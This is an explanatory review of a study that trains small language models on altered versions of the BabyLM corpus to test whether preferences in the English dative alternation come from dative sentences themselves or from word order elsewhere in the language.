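# Direct and Indirect Evidence for the Dative Alternation in Language Models: The Study by Yao, Misra, Weissweiler and Mahowald

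## What is the dative alternation, and how can a model's preference be traced to its training data?

The dative alternation lets English speakers describe the same act of giving in two ways. In the double-object dative (DO), the recipient comes directly after the verb, as in "gave the dog a bone". In the prepositional dative (PO), the theme (the thing that changes hands) comes first and the recipient follows "to" or "for", as in "gave a bone to the dog". Many verbs allow both orders, but others sound odd in one of them. For example, "donated the book to the library" sounds fine, but "donated the library the book" does not.

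Where a verb allows both orders, speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who "gave it to the boy who signed up for class". Hardly anyone would say that she "gave the boy who signed up for class it". Speakers also tend to put people and animals before things. Most recipients are animate and most themes are not, so this usually favours the double-object construction (DO). In the example, the two tendencies conflict because the boy is animate and "it" is not, and speakers put the shorter phrase first.

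Linguists can predict these choices rather well. In 2007 Joan Bresnan and three co-authors fitted a regression to datives from Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations. They used 14 hand-annotated features, including animacy and definiteness (the difference between "the man" and "a man"). According to Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, the regression correctly predicted the speaker's choice 92% of the time. *Not all linguistic variation is equally predictable*, a corpus study, describes performance of this kind as near the ceiling. But the figure makes the regression look a little better than it is, because only 37 verbs occur in the Switchboard sample, "give" alone makes up 42% of it, and a crude model based only on five-word strings gets 80% of the cases right.

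To cover more verbs, Hawkins and colleagues built DAIS (Dative Alternation and Information Structure), a set of 5,000 sentence pairs with 200 verbs. They showed 1,011 people 50 pairs each and asked them to move a slider towards the version they preferred, collecting 50,136 judgments. The recipients included phrases such as "him", "the man" and "a man from work". People leaned more towards the DO when the recipient was short or definite and when the theme was indefinite. Recipient length had by far the largest coefficient.

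Beth Levin's standard 1993 classification lists half of the DAIS verbs as allowing only the PO. Yet people rated the DO higher for a supposedly non-alternating verb with a pronoun as recipient than for an alternating verb with a long, indefinite recipient. The human preference is therefore a matter of degree, and any account of its origin has to explain why. Every recipient in DAIS is a person, so these ratings cannot be used to test the effect of recipient animacy.

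Language models, which learn from text to predict the next word, have much the same preferences as people. In *Do RNNs learn human-like abstract word order preferences?* (2019), Futrell and Levy tested two recurrent networks, an older kind of model, on 16 dative items. Like the human raters, both networks favoured the PO when the recipient was long and the DO when the theme was long. Hawkins and colleagues found that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, picked the attested form in about 93.5% of the Switchboard cases without any hand-marked features. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025), Tur, Kamath and Reddy found that large models' preferences also broadly match people's across four constructions, including the dative. By 2025 few researchers doubted that models had the preference, but they did not know how models acquired it.

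### Direct and indirect evidence

A model may learn the preference from datives. Its training text contains sentences like "gave it to the boy who signed up for class" and few or none like "gave the boy who signed up for class it", so the model gives a higher probability to new sentences that resemble the first kind. Yao and colleagues call this direct evidence.

The preference could also come from other parts of the language. English speakers put short phrases before long ones, and animate ones before inanimate ones, in many sentences that have nothing to do with giving. Futrell and Levy find that the same factors affect the choice between "gave up the habit" and "gave the habit up", and between "the movie's title" and "the title of the movie". They describe these factors as very general patterns across languages. A model could learn this broad tendency and apply it to datives, in which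 case the evidence is indirect.

Both accounts are plausible, but studying a model trained on ordinary English can't distinguish them. Ordinary English contains short-first order both in datives and in other constructions, so the model would learn a short-first dative preference on either account. Testing the finished model more carefully does not help, because the accounts differ only in what they predict for a model trained on different text.

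Yao and colleagues therefore use controlled rearing, which means training models from scratch on deliberately altered versions of one corpus and comparing what they learn. If a model trained without any datives still favours short-first datives, then datives cannot be the only source of the preference. The method is impossible with children but practical with small models. Each training run in the study took 11 hours on a single graphics processor, and the whole project needed 33 runs.

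*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that removing the direct evidence can show that indirect evidence exists, but not what it consists of. It proposes working backwards with influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a given behaviour. This means discarding the sentences that count as direct evidence and examining the 60,000 most influential of the rest. Altering the corpus, by contrast, only tests a source that researchers have already thought of. Yao and colleagues had one in mind, the general short-first order of English, and manipulated it in their second experiment.

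### The corpus and the model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log probability of a whole sentence:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give the sentences in the corpus higher probabilities. It includes no explicit definition of a recipient and no instruction to treat datives differently from other sentences.

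This makes language models better suited to the question than many earlier simulations of dative learning. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (Misra and Kim, 2024) describes a Bayesian learner from 2010 whose input was counts of how often each verb occurred in the DO and in the PO. That learner could not use indirect evidence because its input contained none. A language model trains on every sentence in the corpus, including those without a dative.

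The corpus is the 2023 BabyLM collection, about 100 million words that competition organisers assembled for training models on a roughly human amount of language. Yao and colleagues left out one portion because its special symbols and missing sentence breaks made datives hard to find, leaving around 88 million words. Misra and Kim put a soft upper limit of one million words a month on what an American child hears. At that rate, a child would take a little over seven years to hear as many words as the corpus contains.

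Yao and colleagues then used an automatic parser to search the text for datives. They included sentences of the "baked me a cake" type and accepted some false hits, such as "burning it to the ground", because missing a dative would harm their study more than including a spurious one. The search found 139,249 DOs and 118,040 POs. For the baseline model, which they call "default", they kept 66,822 of each in their original wording, so the two forms are equally common in the default corpus, unlike in the text the parser searched.

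The models follow the OPT design, with 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, close to the size of the smallest GPT-2. Training starts from random values that can affect the result, so Yao and colleagues trained three models with different random seeds on each version of the corpus.

### Measuring a preference

To measure a model's preference between the two forms of a dative, Yao and colleagues compare the log probabilities, each divided by the length of its sentence:

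DO preference score = log P(DO) / |DO| − log P(PO) / |PO|

A positive score means the model favours the DO. The division corrects for the PO's extra word, "to" or "for", since every extra word lowers a sentence's total probability.

In an invented example, a model assigns "She gave the dog a bone" (DO) a log probability of −24.0 and "She gave a bone to the dog" (PO) a log probability of −25.2. If each word is one token, the sentences have six and seven tokens. The DO averages −24.0 / 6 = −4.0 per token and the PO averages −25.2 / 7 = −3.6. The score is therefore −4.0 − (−3.6) = −0.4, which indicates a preference for the PO.

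In this example, the DO is the more probable sentence overall, but the PO has the better per-word average because "to" is easy to predict. This may partly explain why the default model scores about −0.46 on pairs whose recipient and theme match in length and animacy. The level of the score means little by itself, and the study's conclusions depend on how the score changes with the recipient and theme.

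Yao and colleagues needed test sentences with varied recipients and themes, so they sampled 1,000 DOs and 1,000 POs from a part of BabyLM reserved for testing. They checked by hand that each was a real dative with a verb that generally alternates, then built the missing counterpart of each. To turn a PO into a DO, they dropped the preposition and swapped the two phrases. To turn a DO into a PO, they had to choose between "to" and "for". They followed Levin's classification where it covered the verb, and otherwise used whichever version was more probable under a larger language model, Llama 3.2. This produced 2,000 pairs with 76 different verbs. Some of the constructed sentences sound odd, which is deliberate, because a test of the preference has to include the forms that people avoid.

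The length difference for each pair is the logarithm of the recipient's length minus the logarithm of the theme's length. For the recipient "the boy who signed up for class" and the theme "it", that is log 7 − log 1, or about 1.95 with natural logarithms. For "the dog" and "a bone" it is zero. A negative correlation between this difference and a model's DO score indicates a preference for short-first order, because such a model's DO score should fall as the recipient gets longer relative to the theme. Yao and colleagues reverse the sign in one passage, but their averages (−0.886 for the attested DOs, where recipients are short, and 0.199 for the attested POs) fit only the definition given here.

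Animacy works similarly. The animacy difference is 1 when only the recipient is animate, −1 when only the theme is, and 0 when both or neither are. A positive effect means the model prefers to put the animate argument first.

### What the default model learned

Yao and colleagues first compared the default model with people on the 3,672 DAIS pairs whose verbs, 155 in all, occur as datives in the training corpus. They averaged the model's scores and the human ratings for each verb. The correlation between these averages was 0.50, against 0.59 for GPT-2 small on the same verbs. This gap is surprisingly small, since Hawkins and colleagues estimate that GPT-2 was trained on 8 billion tokens, roughly ninety times as many as the default model. Both models are still far below the correlation of about 0.95 between two halves of the human participants.

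Averaging by verb also means that this correlation measures verb bias, the degree to which each verb favours one form, and not whether the model responds to length as people do. The DAIS comparison with human acceptability data uses only verb averages and covers only the default model. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), a later study of the same alternation, overstates this gap when it lists the lack of any such comparison in the work of Yao and colleagues.

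Across the 2,000 test pairs, the correlation between length difference and DO score was −0.43 for the best of the three default models, so length alone accounts for a bit under a fifth of the variation in that model's scores. Yao and colleagues also fitted a regression to all three models, using length and animacy as predictors and allowing for differences between verbs. The length coefficient was −0.174 (p < .0001). If the length measure uses natural logarithms, this coefficient implies that doubling the recipient's length relative to the theme's lowers the DO score by about 0.12.

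Some of the length effect in the regression may instead reflect whether a phrase is a pronoun or a full noun phrase. Short phrases are often pronouns, and English speakers have a separate tendency to put pronouns early. Yao and colleagues labelled the pronouns in their test set but did not include them in the regression.

The result for animacy is much less clear. The raw scores show an animate-first trend, with the strongest lean to the DO when the recipient is animate and the theme is not. In the regression, the coefficient was 0.065 and not statistically significant (p = .11). Yao and colleagues trace the trend to particular verbs. The default model favours "write me a letter" over "write a letter to me", but "leave it to me" over "leave me it". A second regression, which pools the default models with those trained on altered corpora, gives the default an animacy coefficient of 0.091,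 which is significant (p < .001). The length coefficient is similar in the two analyses (−0.174 and −0.189). Only about 340 of the 2,000 test pairs have an inanimate recipient, so both regressions have fairly little data for estimating the effect of animacy.

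## What happens when the dative sentences are balanced, reversed or removed?

In their first experiment, Yao and colleagues rewrote or deleted the datives in the training corpus, and in one condition they also deleted some similar sentences. This required finding almost every dative among roughly nine million sentences.

### Finding the datives

They used spaCy, a parser that links each verb to the words that depend on it and labels the links. A sentence counted as a DO if a verb had a direct and an indirect object. It counted as a PO if a verb had a direct object and a phrase with "to", or a phrase with "for" that spaCy labelled as dative.

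The definition is broad because a false alarm such as "burning it to the ground" only removes one harmless sentence from a corpus meant to contain no datives. A missed dative stays in the corpus, and any short-first preference in the resulting model might come from it. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* uses spaCy to count how often each verb occurs in each form. Its patterns are stricter because false alarms would distort its results, and between 92% and 96% of the sentences they pick out are correct.

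Even the broad search misses some datives. Yao and colleagues checked manually and found that most of the missed sentences were of two kinds. One has a clause where the theme would be, as in "So you're telling me this is over?", and the other has a "for" phrase that spaCy does not label as dative, as in "He played 38 games for Japan until 1971". The researchers excluded all such sentences from the part of the corpus meant to be free of datives.

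They then read 4,000 randomly chosen sentences from the part that should contain no datives, each more than five tokens long, and found one: "they gave the poor professor divers and sundry medicines". Here "divers" is an old spelling of "diverse", and spaCy had taken "professor divers" for a compound noun. They call the resulting figure of 0.025% the recall rate, but recall is the share of all datives that a search finds, while this is the share of the sentences checked that were datives. At that rate, nine million sentences would contain an estimated 2,250 missed datives.

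Yao and colleagues call this figure a "conservative upper bound", which is too strong. It is the best single guess from a sample of 4,000 with one missed dative. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 missed datives to about 12,500. The sample also left out very short sentences such as "Give me that", so the estimate depends on spaCy doing equally well on those. Still, even 12,500 would be less than a tenth of the 133,644 datives in the default corpus.

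To offset the missed datives, they borrowed a safeguard from *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024), an earlier study of the rare pattern "a beautiful five days". Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 examples of the pattern in the BabyLM corpus and assumed that they had missed another 300. They trained extra models on corpora that included 300 scrambled versions, such as "a five beautiful days", and their conclusions did not change.

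Yao and colleagues also added 2,250 counterfactual datives, which are datives rewritten in the form the speaker or writer did not use. They judged that the search was twice as likely to miss a DO as a PO, so they added 1,500 in the DO form and 750 in the PO form. The "no-datives" corpus therefore contains a few thousand datives, whose preferences should roughly cancel out. If the search missed fewer than 2,250, the additions tilt the corpus slightly against short-first order, which makes a short-first result more convincing. If it missed 12,500, about 10,000 ordinary datives have no counterfactual datives to offset them.

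### Four altered corpora

The table shows what happens to the sentence "I gave the dog a bone" in each corpus and how strongly the models trained on that corpus favour short-first order. The correlations come from the best of the three models trained on each corpus, and the coefficients come from a regression on all three. More negative values mean a stronger short-first preference.

| Corpus | "I gave the dog a bone" | Length correlation | Length coefficient | Significance |
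|---|---|---|---|---|
| default | kept | −0.43 | −0.174 | p < .0001 |
| balanced | kept, with "I gave a bone to the dog" added | −0.33 | −0.081 | p < .001 |
| swapped-datives | replaced by "I gave a bone to the dog" | 0.03 | −0.012 | not significant |
| no-datives | deleted | −0.24 | −0.048 | p < .05 |
| no-2postverbal | deleted, along with other sentences that have two phrases after the verb | −0.22 | −0.056 | p < .01 |

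The significance column shows whether each coefficient differs from zero. In the pooled regression, which compares the four altered models with the default, the length effect is significantly weaker in all four (p < .001).

The coefficients fall further than the correlations. The balanced model's correlation is about three quarters of the default model's, but its coefficient is less than half. The correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, and the coefficient measures how much they change with it. If a model's scores vary less overall, its coefficient can fall more than its correlation, so the coefficient is the better guide to the size of the effect.

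For the balanced corpus, Yao and colleagues took 32,850 attested DOs and 32,850 attested POs and added the other form of each. The total number of datives stays about the same as in the default corpus. Every short-first dative now has a long-first counterpart with the same verb, recipient and theme, so the datives no longer show any link between length and order. They also show no verb bias, because each verb occurs equally often in both forms.

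A model that learned its length preference only by counting patterns in datives should have no length effect when the datives are balanced. The effect is about half its default size, which is good evidence that sentences other than datives contribute to it. The test is demanding because the balanced datives are themselves evidence that length makes no difference.

The broad search may damage this corpus. For example, the rewriting procedure would mistake "burning it to the ground" for a dative and pair it with the nonsensical "burning the ground it". Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a stricter definition, which counts only verbs that Levin classifies as dative or benefactive (the "baked me a cake" type), and only in the forms that her classification allows. This excludes about 10% of the DOs and 43% of the POs. The results barely change, with a length coefficient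 of −0.174 for the strict default model and −0.072 for the strict balanced one. Yao and colleagues did not train a strict version of the swapped model, where bad rewrites could matter more because the original sentences are gone.

In the **swapped** condition, each of the 133,644 selected datives appears only in the form its speaker or writer did not use. If datives were the only source of the preference, the model should favour long-first order about as strongly as the default model favours short-first. Instead the length effect is close to zero, with a slightly positive correlation and a slightly negative coefficient. Yao and colleagues write at one point that the swapped models show effects opposite to the default's, but these results make that doubtful for length.

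The most obvious reason is that the rest of the corpus is still ordinary English, so the reversed datives have to outweigh everything else that favours short-first order. Reversed datives may also be harder to learn because they don't fit the rest of English. Misra and Mahowald found something similar when they replaced every phrase like "a beautiful five days" in their corpus with the order "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that corpus passed 37% of the tests on the scrambled order, although they had seen many examples of it. Models trained with the real pattern removed passed 47% of the tests on the real pattern without having seen any examples.

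The swapped corpus cannot distinguish between these two explanations. It does show that datives matter a great deal, because the length effect nearly vanishes even though the other sentences are the same as in the default corpus.

Removing the datives tests more directly whether other sentences can produce the preference. In the balanced corpus, the datives are evidence against a length effect, whereas here there is almost no dative evidence either way. The coefficient shrinks to −0.048, a little over a quarter of the default's, but remains significant, though only at p < .05. Missed datives would also distort the result most in this condition. If their true number is near the top of the interval, they might account for some of this small effect.

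Removing direct evidence does not always matter this much. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words, with and without sentences that directly illustrate certain English rules, such as how to form a yes/no question from a sentence with two auxiliary verbs. Removing those sentences had no consistent effect. With 50 million words, their transformers (the same broad type of network as OPT) averaged 69.0% correct without the sentences and 66.9% with them.

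But direct evidence for the question rule made up only about 0.2% of Yang and colleagues' corpus, while datives make up about 1.5% of the default corpus, so deleting datives removes much more. Yang and colleagues also note that their filter removed many ordinary questions and so changed the make-up of the remaining text. Any broad filter, including the one for datives, can have this side effect.

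**No verbs with two postverbal arguments.** A model trained without datives could still learn from constructions that closely resemble them. English speakers can say "Jack sprayed the paint on the wall" or "Jack sprayed the wall with the paint", and they may put the shorter phrase first there too. To rule this out, Yao and colleagues also deleted sentences in which a verb has two objects, or an object and any prepositional phrase. This removes "Martha carved a toy out of the piece of wood" and even "He eats the green melon from the shop with a fork".

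The extra deletion makes almost no difference. The coefficient is −0.056, which is slightly stronger than when only the datives are removed, though the effect is slightly weaker by the correlation and the pooled regression. The remaining effect therefore does not require constructions that resemble the dative. Missed datives also become a less likely explanation, since the wider search should catch some that the first one missed. It would still miss the sentence about the poor professor's medicines, because spaCy identified only one object there.

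Neither deletion shows what the remaining sentences contribute. Models may learn a general short-first tendency from them, which the second experiment tests with reordered corpora. They may also learn which words rarely appear next to each other. English rarely puts "it" straight after a noun in any construction, so a model could give "She gave the boy who signed up for class it" a low probability just because it ends in "class it", without having learned anything about length.

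### Why do balanced datives leave a stronger effect than none?

The length coefficient is larger in magnitude for the balanced models (−0.081) than for the models without datives (−0.048). This is odd because balanced datives contain no preference for short-first order, so adding them to the corpus should not strengthen one. Yao and colleagues do not explain the difference or test whether it is significant, although the correlations and the pooled regression both show a difference in the same direction.

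It would make sense if models learn more from a natural dative than from its reversed twin. Suppose that the contributions of different sentences simply add up, and that everything outside the datives contributes −0.048. The natural datives in the default corpus must then contribute the other −0.126. In the swapped corpus, the reversed datives move the coefficient only from −0.048 to −0.012, a change of 0.036. A corpus with half of each should therefore end up at:

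−0.048 − 0.063 + 0.018 = −0.093

The observed −0.081 is close to that. On this account, the two halves of the balanced corpus are the same size, but the natural half has more effect because it fits the rest of English. The balanced corpus would then be a less neutral test than it looks. Part of its length effect would come from datives, but only because the rest of the language makes some datives easier to learn than others.

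Another possibility is that a model must learn the dative construction before a general preference can affect how it scores datives. A model that has hardly ever seen "gave" with two objects may assign low probability to both versions of a test sentence, and its scores may then depend less on length. Datives in any order would teach it the construction, and the rest of the corpus would supply the preference. Training on a corpus whose only datives have a recipient and theme of equal length could help separate the two explanations. These datives would teach the construction without favouring short-first or long-first order, so a stronger length effect than in the no-datives models would support the second explanation.

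### Animacy

The results for animacy are much weaker. When Yao and colleagues analyse each corpus separately, the animacy coefficient is not significantly different from zero for the default corpus or any altered one, so there is no clear overall preference for the alterations to weaken. The coefficient is 0.032 for the balanced models, about half the default's, and between −0.036 and −0.007 for the other three altered corpora.

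The pooled regression gives a different result. The animate-first effect is significant in the default models and significantly lower in all four altered conditions. The implied effect is close to zero in the balanced models and in both sets of models without datives, and −0.104 in the swapped models. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the animate-first tendency depends on direct evidence and reverses when the dative sentences are reversed.

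The pooled result calls for caution. Both regressions allow the animacy effect to differ between verbs, but the pooled one assumes that each alteration shifts the effect by the same amount for every verb. Yao and colleagues report that balancing and swapping affect some verbs far more than others, and ignoring such differences tends to make p-values too small. The separate regressions avoid this problem but use less data.

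The test set worsens this problem because most of its few inanimate recipients are in sentences whose speaker or writer chose the PO. Recipients are animate in 95.1% of the attested DOs and 71% of the attested POs, which leaves about 49 inanimate recipients among the DOs and 290 among the POs.

Many of those speakers may have had little choice, because the DO usually implies that the recipient comes to have the theme. "Sent London a letter" therefore sounds wrong if London is just a destination. A low DO score for such a sentence may reflect this restriction on meaning rather than a preference for putting animate phrases first. A fair test of word order would need inanimate recipients that sound acceptable in both forms, such as "the door" in "gave the door a coat of paint".

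The clearest pattern is still the difference between verbs. When the recipient is more animate than the theme, "sell" and "leave" strongly favour the PO, while "bring" and "write" favour the DO. An average over verbs like these can easily be near zero even if the model has definite preferences for each one.

Yao and colleagues find that the models trained without datives show a pattern across verbs similar to that of the default models, though somewhat weaker. They suggest that other uses of the same verbs provide indirect evidence, which is plausible. For example, "leave it" is a common phrase, and a model that has learned it from non-dative sentences could assign a higher probability to "leave it to me" than to "leave me it". But that would reflect knowledge of which words follow particular verbs, not a general animate-first tendency.

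The evidence for the similarity is also thin. It rests on a plot of the verbs' animacy effects, and the study gives no measure of how closely the two sets of models agree. The 76 verbs have about 340 inanimate recipients between them, an average of only four or five per verb. All the models were scored on the same sentences, so a few unusual sentences could produce matching patterns in both sets.

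## Does word order in the rest of the language shape the dative preference?

Models trained without datives or similar constructions keep about a third of the default models' length effect (−0.056 against −0.174). Yao and colleagues suspected that this remaining effect comes from the general short-first order of English. In their second experiment, they rearranged the sentences of the no-2postverbal corpus, which has no datives, to put short phrases first, long phrases first, or a random mixture of the two. If general word order matters, the dative preference should shift with it.

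### Rearranging a sentence by length

The method uses spaCy to parse each sentence into a dependency tree, in which every word but one depends on another word, its head. In "He uses a fork to eat the green melon from the shop", the top word is "uses". Three phrases depend on it: "he" (one word), "a fork" (two words) and "to eat the green melon from the shop" (eight words). Inside the longest phrase, "to" and "the green melon from the shop" depend on "eat", while "the", "green" and "from the shop" depend on "melon".

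The algorithm works from the bottom of the tree upwards. At each head, it sorts the dependent phrases by length and puts them back into the positions that dependents held in the original sentence. "Uses" therefore still has one phrase before it and two after it, but the phrases may have changed places. In this example, phrases of equal length stay in their original order.

The short-first version of the sentence is the same as the original, because "he", "a fork" and the eight-word phrase are already ordered from shortest to longest, as are the dependents of "eat" and "melon".

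For the long-first version, the algorithm begins with "melon", which has two positions before it and one after. "From the shop" is the longest dependent and takes the first position, which gives "from the shop the melon green". This phrase is longer than "to", so it moves in front of "eat". Finally the whole eight-word phrase moves in front of "uses", and "he" goes to the end:

"from the shop the melon green eat to uses a fork he"

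For the random-first corpus, the algorithm randomly picks short-first or long-first order for each head. In Yao and colleagues' example, only the dependents of "uses" have changed places: "to eat the green melon from the shop uses a fork he".

The fourth corpus is also long-first, but every head comes after all its dependents. The verb therefore comes last in its clause, and "from" follows "the shop":

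"the shop from the green melon to eat a fork he uses"

Yao and colleagues include this head-final version because some verb-final languages favour long-first order. They cite a 2001 study by Hiroko Yamashita and Franklin Chang, who found that Japanese speakers tend to put long phrases before short ones. The opposite preferences of English and Japanese may both come from a tendency across languages to keep a head and its dependents close together. Futrell, Levy and Gibson argue for this tendency in *Dependency locality as an explanatory principle for word order* (2020), with evidence from large corpora.

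Suppose an English verb is followed by a two-word phrase and a six-word phrase, each starting with its head. If the short phrase comes first, the heads are one and three words from the verb, a total of four. If the long phrase comes first, they are one and seven words away, a total of eight. In a language where heads come last, the order is mirrored, so the total is four when the long phrase comes first and eight when the short one does. Not every head-final language clearly prefers long-first order, but the two do occur together in natural languages. The plain long-first corpus combines long-first order with English head positions, which is much stranger.

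### How short-first is English already?

About 70% of the sentences in the starting corpus are already in full short-first order, and 44% are in full long-first order. The groups overlap because a sentence counts as both if none of its heads has more than one dependent. Among the remaining sentences, 53% are fully short-first and 16% fully long-first. Together, these percentages imply that roughly a third of the sentences in the corpus have no head with more than one dependent.

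A sentence can also be partly in order, so Yao and colleagues counted the swaps of neighbouring phrases needed to sort each sentence. This count equals the number of pairs in the wrong order. A head with n dependents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so sorting them takes at most that many swaps.

For example, the verb in "The old man ate soup very quickly" has dependents of three words, one word and two words, in that order. Sorting them shortest first takes two of three possible swaps, because "the old man" has to move past both of the others. "Man" has two dependents, "the" and "old", which add a fourth possible swap but don't need it because they are equally long. The sentence therefore needs two of four possible swaps, or 50%. Sorting longest first would take one swap, or 25%, to put "very quickly" before "soup".

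For sentences that can be rearranged, putting them in short-first order takes 23.8% of the maximum number of swaps on average, and putting them in long-first order takes 53.2%. The remaining 23% must be pairs of equal length. Excluding those, about 69% of the pairs are already short-first, so English clearly tends toward short-first order but has many exceptions.

Sorting the example into short-first order gives "soup ate very quickly the old man". The short-first corpus orders subjects and objects by length, even when this puts the object before the subject, so it is not simply English with a stronger tendency to put short phrases first.

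### The preference follows the order of the corpus

Yao and colleagues used the same 2,000 pairs of datives as before to score the models trained on each reordered corpus. The four corpora contain the same sentences, so the researchers did not add counterfactual datives to offset any that the search had missed. The last column comes from a second regression, which combines the four sets of models and uses random-first as the baseline.

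| Corpus | Length coefficient | Significance | Difference from random-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| short-first | −0.064 | p < .01 | −0.055 (p < .001) |
| random-first | −0.017 | not significant | baseline |
| long-first | 0.010 | not significant | +0.039 (p < .001) |
| head-final long-first | 0.055 | p < .001 | +0.080 (p < .001) |

The coefficients fall in the predicted order. Random-first models have no clear length preference, short-first models favour short-first datives, and head-final models favour long-first datives. The order of random-first and long-first models is the least certain, because neither coefficient differs significantly from zero on its own. The combined regression, like the earlier pooled one, may give p-values that are too small.

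The head-final result is the most striking because the head-final models are the only ones in the study that significantly favour long-first datives. Reversing all the datives in otherwise ordinary English only brought the length effect to about zero, but in the head-final models the effect changes direction, even though they saw almost no datives.

However, making the corpus fully short-first only moves the coefficient from −0.056 to −0.064, although the algorithm changed nearly half of the sentences it could rearrange. Yao and colleagues expected the two corpora to give similar results because English is already strongly short-first. Training on a fully short-first corpus without datives produces only a little over a third of the default models' length effect. General word order can create a dative preference, but this experiment gives no evidence that it could create one of the usual strength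 by itself.

### Are some of the models just worse?

Models trained on scrambled text may learn less about language in general. If so, a weak length effect might only mean that a model has learned very little about anything. Yao and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower values are better. Yao and colleagues measured each model's perplexity on 10,000 validation sentences, rearranged in the same way as that model's training text.

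The long-first models had lower perplexity than the random-first models but a weaker short-first preference. If poor learning caused the gradient, the long-first models should have kept more of the preference. Yao and colleagues cautiously conclude that perplexity does not fully explain the pattern.

The check has a weakness that they do not mention. Random-first text is harder for any model to predict, because nothing in a sentence indicates which order the algorithm chose for the next head, whereas the long-first corpus follows a fixed rule. A difference in perplexity between the two may therefore come from the texts and be a poor measure of how much the models learned. Perplexity on rearranged text also doesn't measure how well a model handles the test sentences, which are in ordinary English. The direction of the head-final result is better evidence against poor learning as the explanation,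 since poor learning should push a preference towards zero and there is no obvious reason why it would reverse it.

### Which change in word order matters?

The four corpora differ only in word order, so the gradient is causal evidence that word order outside datives affects the dative length preference. But sorting by length also changes many other things, any of which might contribute. Yao and colleagues do not raise the objections that follow.

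The corpora preserve different amounts of ordinary English. About 70% of the sentences in the short-first corpus are unchanged, compared with 44% in the long-first corpus. The head-final corpus must preserve fewer still, because even "from the shop" becomes "the shop from". The more a corpus favours long-first order, the less ordinary English it contains, and models trained on less ordinary English should show any English preference more weakly. This might explain much of the difference between the short-first and random-first models, though not the reversal in the head-final ones.

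A better control would sort the dependents by a rule unrelated to length, such as alphabetical order. That corpus would be as regular as the long-first one and about as far from English, but it would favour neither long nor short phrases. If models trained on it had a length coefficient near that of the long-first models, the loss of English word order would be the more likely cause.

A related problem is that the test sentences keep English order for every model, but the head-final models learned a language in which verbs follow their objects and prepositions follow their nouns. Both "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog" are badly formed in that language, so it is hard to know what a preference between them means. It would help to test these models on datives with the verb at the end, varying only the order of the recipient and theme. A long-first preference there would show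 that the models had extended the rule to a construction missing from their training data. The present result, which is harder to interpret, shows that long-first order in one kind of language raises the relative probability of long-first strings in another.

The reordering also creates sequences that look somewhat like datives. The starting corpus excludes verbs with two objects, but the long-first version of the example ends in "uses a fork he", where two noun phrases follow a verb and the longer one comes first, much as in "gave the boy it". The head-final version contains a similar sequence, "eat a fork he uses", although "a fork" and "he" belong to "uses". A model that learns from strings of words could pick up a long-first preference from these sequences without learning anything about the language as a whole. The evidence would still be indirect, since none of these sentences is a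 dative, but it would be much closer to datives than a general tendency to put long phrases first.

Most pronouns are one word long, so the short-first algorithm moves them towards the start of a clause and the long-first algorithm moves them towards the end. Models might therefore learn where pronouns go, or simply that "he" and "it" often follow a noun. Either would produce a length effect in the many test sentences with a pronoun as recipient or theme. Yao and colleagues could check this by repeating the analysis with their existing models on test pairs without pronouns. If the gradient remained, length would be a much more convincing explanation.

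A broader test could use the other constructions that Tur and colleagues studied: sentences in which a long object moves to the end, verbs with a movable particle such as "up", and sentences with several prepositional phrases. If models learn a general length preference from the reordered corpora, it should also appear in these constructions. For example, the short-first models should have a weaker preference than the long-first models for "gave the habit that worried her doctor up". A gradient found only in datives would suggest that the models had learned something narrower, perhaps from the dative-like sequences that the reordering creates.

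The study has no matching experiment for animacy. The reordered corpora sort phrases only by length, and Yao and colleagues did not predict how this would affect the animacy effect. None of the four animacy coefficients differs significantly from zero. In the combined regression, however, the animacy effect is 0.060 lower in the head-final models than in the random-first models (p < .001), and 0.032 higher in the long-first models (p < .05). The head-final and long-first corpora both put long phrases first, and no simple account of that order predicts opposite changes in the two. This is another reason to be careful with small differences in these pooled analyses.

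A proper test would sort phrases by animacy, with people and animals first in one corpus and last in another. These corpora would be harder to build than the length corpora, which only require counting words, because whether a noun refers to something alive often depends on context. Yao and colleagues labelled animacy by hand for 2,000 test pairs, but a reordered corpus would need automatic labels for millions of sentences.

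## What do the findings mean for debates about how language is learned?

Children learning English have to work out which sentences to avoid as well as which to use. They hear both "gave the library the books" and "gave the books to the library", so they could reasonably conclude that "donate" allows both orders too. Adults find "donated the library the books" odd, yet hardly anyone told them so, and parents rarely correct children's grammar systematically. Never having heard a sentence is weak evidence that it is unacceptable, because a child has never heard most acceptable sentences either. Linguists call this problem Baker's paradox, after a 1979 paper by C. L. Baker. Children do apply patterns too broadly at first, with sentences like "Mom laughed the baby" for "Mom made the baby laugh", but they eventually stop.

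The length effect that Yao and colleagues studied is an easier part of this problem, because learners can observe which form people prefer in which circumstances. To learn that "donate" resists the DO, a child has to infer it from the absence of such sentences. Yao and colleagues tested verbs that generally alternate, so their results do not show whether models learn such restrictions.

Their balanced corpus could even hide a restriction, because it pairs sentences like "donated the books to the library" with a DO version that speakers avoid. The models trained without datives would be more useful here, because if they disfavoured the DO more with "donate" than with "give", the restriction would have to come at least partly from other sentences.

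### Evidence for a form and evidence against it

Most researchers who alter a model's training text look for evidence that supports a form. Misra and Mahowald's study of "a beautiful five days", the forerunner of the dative study, found that models can partly learn this pattern from phrases such as "six months is all I need", where a plural amount is also treated as a single thing. But for fixed pairs such as "peanut butter and jelly", researchers have found that models largely memorise the preferred order. Such pairs recur word for word, while whole dative sentences rarely do, which may be why general patterns can matter more for the dative.

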